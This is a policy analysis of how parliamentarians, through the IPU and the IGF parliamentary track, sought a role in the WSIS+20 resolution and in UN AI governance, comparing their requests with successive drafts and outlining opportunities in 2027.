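In autumn 2026, the IPU turned to the extreme risks of AI. The IPU's *Artificial intelligence* lists an opinion piece of 29 September calling for democratic leadership on AI, and an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, on parliaments' role in addressing those risks. The brief is meant to give lawmakers practical steps to strengthen accountability, international cooperation and public safety.

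The IPU also held a webinar on the subject, probably between 29 September and 24 October, in cooperation with the IGF, UNDP, UNESCO and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. The announcement, IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, is undated, but it recommends the opinion piece as reading and gives the time in Central European Summer Time, which ended on 25 October. An IPU news item of 22 October about cyberattacks, election threats and democratic oversight of AI may be a report on the webinar.

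The organizers named four areas of concern: AI-enabled cyberattacks, including the risks they pose to the command of nuclear weapons; AI that helps non-experts make biological or chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The track's 2024 and 2025 output documents covered disinformation and cybersecurity in general terms, but not weapons or loss of control.

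The webinar also discussed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025. Its supporters want governments to reach a binding agreement that bans certain uses and capabilities of AI. The IPU argues that parliaments should be involved because setting the limit of acceptable risk means judging what a society will tolerate, and elected representatives should help make that judgement. The listed speakers included Lori Trahan of the US House of Representatives and Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament.

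Parts of this agenda do not fit the AI Dialogue. States excluded military AI from resolution 79/325, so the command of nuclear weapons is probably outside the Dialogue's scope. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes how civil society groups had already asked the first Co-Chairs for red lines prohibiting biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, lethal uses of AI and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas of agreement contain no such prohibitions. The same groups encouraged the Co-Chairs and their secretariat to consult people at the IGF before the second Dialogue. If the new Co-Chairs or their staff come to Nairobi in December 2026, parliamentarians there could make their requests in person, about five months before the session in New York.

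## What parliamentarians asked of the WSIS+20 review, and what the resolution says

In October 2025 the IPU asked governments to write a role for parliaments into the WSIS+20 resolution. The text governments adopted two months later does not mention parliaments, nor do the four draft revisions published in between. Parliamentarians may still benefit indirectly, because governments made the IGF permanent and called on UN bodies to take account of its results.

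### The requests, June to October 2025

The parliamentarians in Lillestrøm had a good opportunity to address the review, since its two co-facilitators were at the same IGF. In the preamble to the IGF's output document of 24 June 2025, they express a wish to engage in the review, and in paragraph 6(e) they encourage parliaments to contribute practical experience to it. They do not propose what the review should decide.

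In paragraph 7, on their own role, the parliamentarians ask the IGF, the IPU, UN organizations and other stakeholders to "further institutionalize the Parliamentary Track across IGF events", encourage parliaments to take part in the main digital governance processes, and invest more in parliaments' skills. They also want structured access to the expertise of the IGF community. They do not define "institutionalize", which could mean a fixed place in the programme, a budget or a formal status.

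The members did not ask for a permanent IGF either, although the forum's mandate was about to run out and the Riyadh text had supported the forum and its funding. The omission probably did no harm, since CADE reports that permanence had broad support among member states.

Most of the document concerns the quality of information online. The members want laws against online harms that respect free expression, protection from harassment for journalists and candidates, and more research into threats to elections in languages other than English. They ask digital platforms to moderate content in line with human rights principles and to protect users equally in every country. They also ask parliaments for data protection, digital identity systems that exclude nobody, and better management of electronic waste.

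The next occasion was on 11 July at the WSIS Forum in Geneva, a yearly UN meeting on carrying out the Summit's results. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and the IPU held a 45-minute dialogue there with legislators from Egypt, Uruguay, Tanzania and Thailand. According to Digital Watch's *High-Level Dialogue* (2025), ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin called the December review a key opportunity to recommit to the aims of WSIS.

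The legislators' proposals were mostly about matters other than the WSIS+20 review, and none of the recommendations that Digital Watch lists includes wording for the resolution. Amira Saber, who had introduced Egypt's first bill on AI governance, wanted training for parliamentarians and debt relief for poorer countries in exchange for spending on digitalization. Neema Lugangira of Tanzania asked the ITU and the IPU to arrange meetings with senior technology executives, pointing out that some companies' annual sales exceed the national income of the countries trying to regulate them. Rodrigo Goni of Uruguay said a parliament that only reacts to digital change is useless.

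At the same session, IPU Secretary General Martin Chungong said he would like to take some of what he heard at the Geneva dialogue to the World Conference of Speakers of Parliament, also in Geneva, at the end of the month. The Lillestrøm members had wanted their results to go there too, but it is unclear whether anyone presented their text to the Speakers. The Speakers could have passed it on to their governments, but they were not negotiating the resolution themselves.

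Andy Richardson of the IPU made the most direct request, at an online consultation on 14 October. In *Contribution to the WSIS+20 Virtual Stakeholder Consultations* (Richardson, 2025), he asked for the resolution to include "provisions for systematic parliamentary engagement in WSIS and IGF processes". He based the request on Action 55 of the Pact for the Future.

Richardson argued that parliaments bring democratic legitimacy, can turn principles into binding law, and can hold governments to their commitments. He said people worried about automation or their children's safety online contact their elected representatives, not technical committees. He presented parliaments as adding to the multi-stakeholder model rather than competing with it.

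This is a reasonable case for listening to legislators, especially where a UN commitment depends on national law. But the statement contains no draft wording or explanation of what "systematic" engagement would require. The term might have meant an annual hearing, a seat in consultations or just a mention in a list.

### The requests in the drafts

Governments published the first revision 24 days after the IPU's statement. Three more followed on 3, 11 and 13 December, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 17 December. The table compares parliamentarians' main requests with the four revisions and the final text.

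| Request | Revisions 1 to 4 | Resolution 80/173 |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic engagement of parliaments in WSIS and the IGF (IPU) | Absent | Absent |
| Further institutionalize the track (Lillestrøm) | Absent | Absent |
| Encourage parliaments to take part in digital governance (Lillestrøm) | Only "other relevant stakeholders" in general | Unchanged |
| Invest in parliaments' skills (Lillestrøm) | Praise for training civil servants and the judiciary | Unchanged (paragraph 60) |
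| Protect elections online (Lillestrøm) | A general promise to protect democratic processes | Unchanged (paragraph 78) |
| Hold platforms to human rights principles (Lillestrøm) | A general call to companies; social media companies named from the second revision | Included (paragraph 76) |
| Manage electronic waste (Lillestrøm) | Added in the second revision | Included (paragraph 45) |

The last three rows are weak evidence that parliamentarians influenced the resolution. Many governments and campaigners had long been raising these subjects, and the IPU did not mention platforms or electronic waste in October. The first four rows are more informative because few others had a reason to make those requests. But the Lillestrøm members had addressed theirs to the IGF and UN organizations, so governments did not exactly refuse them. The IPU's request is the only one in the table directed at the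 resolution itself.

In paragraph 60, the UN General Assembly commends work to develop the skills of civil servants and the judiciary, but not legislators, though it could easily have included a reference to parliaments there. It also calls for stronger support "in these and other critical areas", so a UN agency could still train legislators under this paragraph. In paragraph 97, the Assembly welcomes the IGF's expert networks, its more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, its Advisory Group and its Leadership Panel, but not the Parliamentary Track.

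These lists changed during drafting. The UN General Assembly's first revision left out the Advisory Group, and the second added it. The fourth, four days before adoption, added people of African descent and local communities to a list of groups underrepresented online. In the first revision, governments already welcomed the participation of "all other relevant stakeholders including youth". Adding parliaments after "youth" would have been a small amendment, though it would have given the IPU less than it had asked for.

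Lateness therefore does not fully explain the result. The IPU cannot take part in negotiations, so it needed a government to propose the change and may not have found one willing to do so. A government may also have proposed it unsuccessfully, but the drafts do not show who proposed what.

The IPU's legal argument, which relied on a commitment in the Pact for the Future, also weakened as the UN General Assembly's draft was revised. Governments reaffirmed the Pact in the second revision, but in the third they only welcomed the holding of the summit that had adopted it. This change probably had nothing to do with parliaments, because governments also loosened several references to the Compact in the same draft.

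### What governments decided about the IGF

In paragraph 99, governments make the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. Previously, its mandate had to be renewed, in 2010 and 2015, and its supporters had to defend its existence each time. The next overall WSIS review is due in 2035, but the forum will not expire if governments fail to agree on a renewal.

The first revision contained only the decision to make the IGF permanent. In the second, governments added that its secretariat would continue in UN DESA "on a stable and sustainable basis with appropriate staffing and resources". They also strengthened their description of the forum, from a "unique" platform in the first draft to the "primary" multi-stakeholder platform for discussing internet governance in the fourth. They had already described it that way in the Compact.

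Paragraph 100 of the resolution matters most for the parliamentarians' output document. In it, governments call on the IGF to report its results to relevant UN bodies, and on those bodies to take the results into account. They name the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which reviews progress on WSIS, and the UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates the agencies involved. Parliamentarians can now cite this paragraph when they send their output document to a UN agency, because the document is part of the IGF's formal record.

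The paragraph does not oblige any agency to answer or act. A UN official also has to find the parliamentarians' points among the results of several hundred sessions. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026), a paper on an IGF webinar held that April, argues that the forum has few ways to ensure that anyone uses its results. It proposes that the IGF choose in advance which UN processes it hopes to influence, match their timetables and make someone responsible for presenting its contributions. The Lillestrøm members had done only part of this when they named the Speakers' conference as a destination.

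Cassa and Esterhuysen also report that speakers at the webinar thought the forum's many activities, including the track, ran in parallel with too little connection between them. If so, the forum's permanence alone will not bring the track closer to the negotiators. David Souter, an expert on digital development who gave the opening address, described permanence as an opportunity, not a solution.

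The resolution does not set a funding amount for the IGF. In paragraph 103, governments call for a stronger secretariat and invite the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the General Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. In the second and third revisions of the text, they had specified that the proposal should combine core UN funding with voluntary contributions. They removed that phrase in the fourth revision, which left the Secretary-General free to suggest another arrangement but gave him no agreed claim on the UN's core budget.

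In April 2026, five months before the deadline, views still differed on where the money should come from. Craig Stanley-Adamson of the UK government defended voluntary contributions as part of the IGF's past success and wanted more from the private sector. Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society, an organization that promotes an open internet, wanted the forum to depend less on voluntary contributions and to have predictable long-term funding. The outcome affects parliamentarians because the Secretariat helps run the parliamentary track and would need staff and money to add the track to more regional meetings.

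### The dispute over a session for governments

The negotiators discussed a separate segment at the IGF for governments rather than for parliamentarians. Some states wanted it so that officials could talk more to each other about digital policy. According to CADE, some of them also saw it as an answer to the Tunis Agenda's call for "enhanced cooperation", under which states had promised each other an equal role in internet public policy.

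Other states feared that a separate segment would make the IGF less multi-stakeholder. Officials might hold their substantive discussions there and treat the other participants as an audience.

The disagreement shows in the wording of successive drafts:

- **First and second revisions (7 November and 3 December):** no segment, only a general wish for more participation by governments from developing countries.
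- **Third revision (11 December):** the IGF should consider a segment for dialogue "between governments and other stakeholder groups".
- **Fourth revision (13 December):** it should work on establishing a segment for dialogue "amongst governments", open to all stakeholders.
- **Resolution (17 December):** it should work towards a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".

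Supporters of the segment got a dialogue among governments. Opponents had the word "segment" removed and secured the participation of everyone else, whom the earlier wording only allowed to attend. The compromise lets the IGF decide the format, so the two sides can continue the argument there.

CADE points out that the IGF already has separate tracks for groups such as parliamentarians, which is a fair reply to anyone who objects to separate sessions in principle. But a governmental session could change the character of the forum in a way that the parliamentary track has not. The track's output document commits no parliament, whereas a joint position by governments could become the starting point for a UN negotiation.

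Speakers at the April webinar discussed how to carry out paragraph 101. Stanley-Adamson warned against creating silos. Isabel Lois of the Swiss government thought a dedicated space could help governments unfamiliar with the IGF take part, provided it did not turn into an intergovernmental track. Cassa and Esterhuysen add that the G77, a group of developing countries, had called for more direct engagement of their governments, and that one extra slot in the programme would not be enough.

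This also matters to parliamentarians, given the complaints in Riyadh that they were being left out. If the organizers treat parliamentarians as stakeholders, a dialogue among governments with all stakeholders present would let them question officials from their own and other countries.

### What governments said about AI

Governments had settled the design of the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue in August 2025, so the WSIS+20 resolution's four paragraphs on AI (84 to 87) deal mainly with skills and resources in developing countries. They encourage partnerships that widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power. They also call on a working group of UN agencies to map existing training, fill the gaps and report to the first AI Dialogue in 2026.

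In the more ambitious first revision, governments asked the Secretary-General to establish an AI research programme and a fellowship for government officials. CADE reports that some states considered such measures important, while others feared they would duplicate existing work. The final text mentions research programmes and a fellowship only as ways for the working group to fill gaps. The fellowship is still for government officials, a term that would not normally include members of parliament.

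Support for the Compact's approach to AI also weakened. Governments reaffirmed the approach in drafts up to the UN General Assembly's third revision, but from the fourth they only "note" it. They also went from welcoming the work to set up the AI Panel to noting it, though they continued to welcome the AI Dialogue. These changes did not affect either body's mandate, but they suggest that some governments had become reluctant to endorse the Compact again.

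### Openings in 2027

Parliamentarians can still seek a mention in the plans for carrying out the resolution. UN agencies organize this work under the WSIS action lines, which are themes such as capacity building and ethics. In paragraph 113, governments ask the agencies responsible to write an implementation road map for each action line, with possible targets and indicators. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, a list of tasks for the UN Group on the Information Society, gives 2027 as the date for reporting on the road maps to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

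The IPU has already begun to pursue this. On 10 July 2026 it held another dialogue at the WSIS Forum, with the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, the UN Development Programme and the ITU. The programme, ITU's *High-Level Dialogue Parliamentarian* (2026), includes a discussion of how the road maps can formally recognize parliaments' work on legislation and oversight. Anda Filip, who had become IPU Secretary General nine days earlier, was to moderate. The listed speakers included the Speaker of Azerbaijan's parliament, the European Parliament's Brando Benifei and Lugangira, by then a former MP.

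The organizers argue that the resolution relies on national legal and regulatory frameworks, and that these depend on parliaments. This is a sensible reading, since the resolution repeatedly mentions such frameworks but does not specify who passes the laws. The organizers also link the dialogue to five action lines, including those on capacity building, ethics and the legal environment for digital development. The programme does not record whether the agencies agreed to anything.

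The IPU has a better chance of influencing the road maps than it had with the resolution. UN agencies write them, so the IPU does not need a government to propose an amendment, and the ITU and the UN Development Programme are already its partners. One indicator could be the number of parliaments that have held a hearing on their country's WSIS commitments. But a road map mainly guides the agencies' own work and would not oblige a government to consult its parliament before the next negotiation.

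The other opportunity to contribute is the General Assembly's review of the Compact, at a high-level meeting during the session that begins in September 2027. Under paragraph 125, the review will draw on contributions from "all relevant stakeholders", the IGF and the agencies in charge of the action lines. The IPU could therefore contribute directly, and parliamentarians could also contribute through the IGF.

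At the April webinar, William Lee of the Australian government urged the IGF to move quickly to show what it can do before the review. The Nairobi meeting in December 2026 may be the last annual IGF before the session opens. To use that meeting, parliamentarians would need to address their output document to the review and propose wording that a government could put forward in New York.
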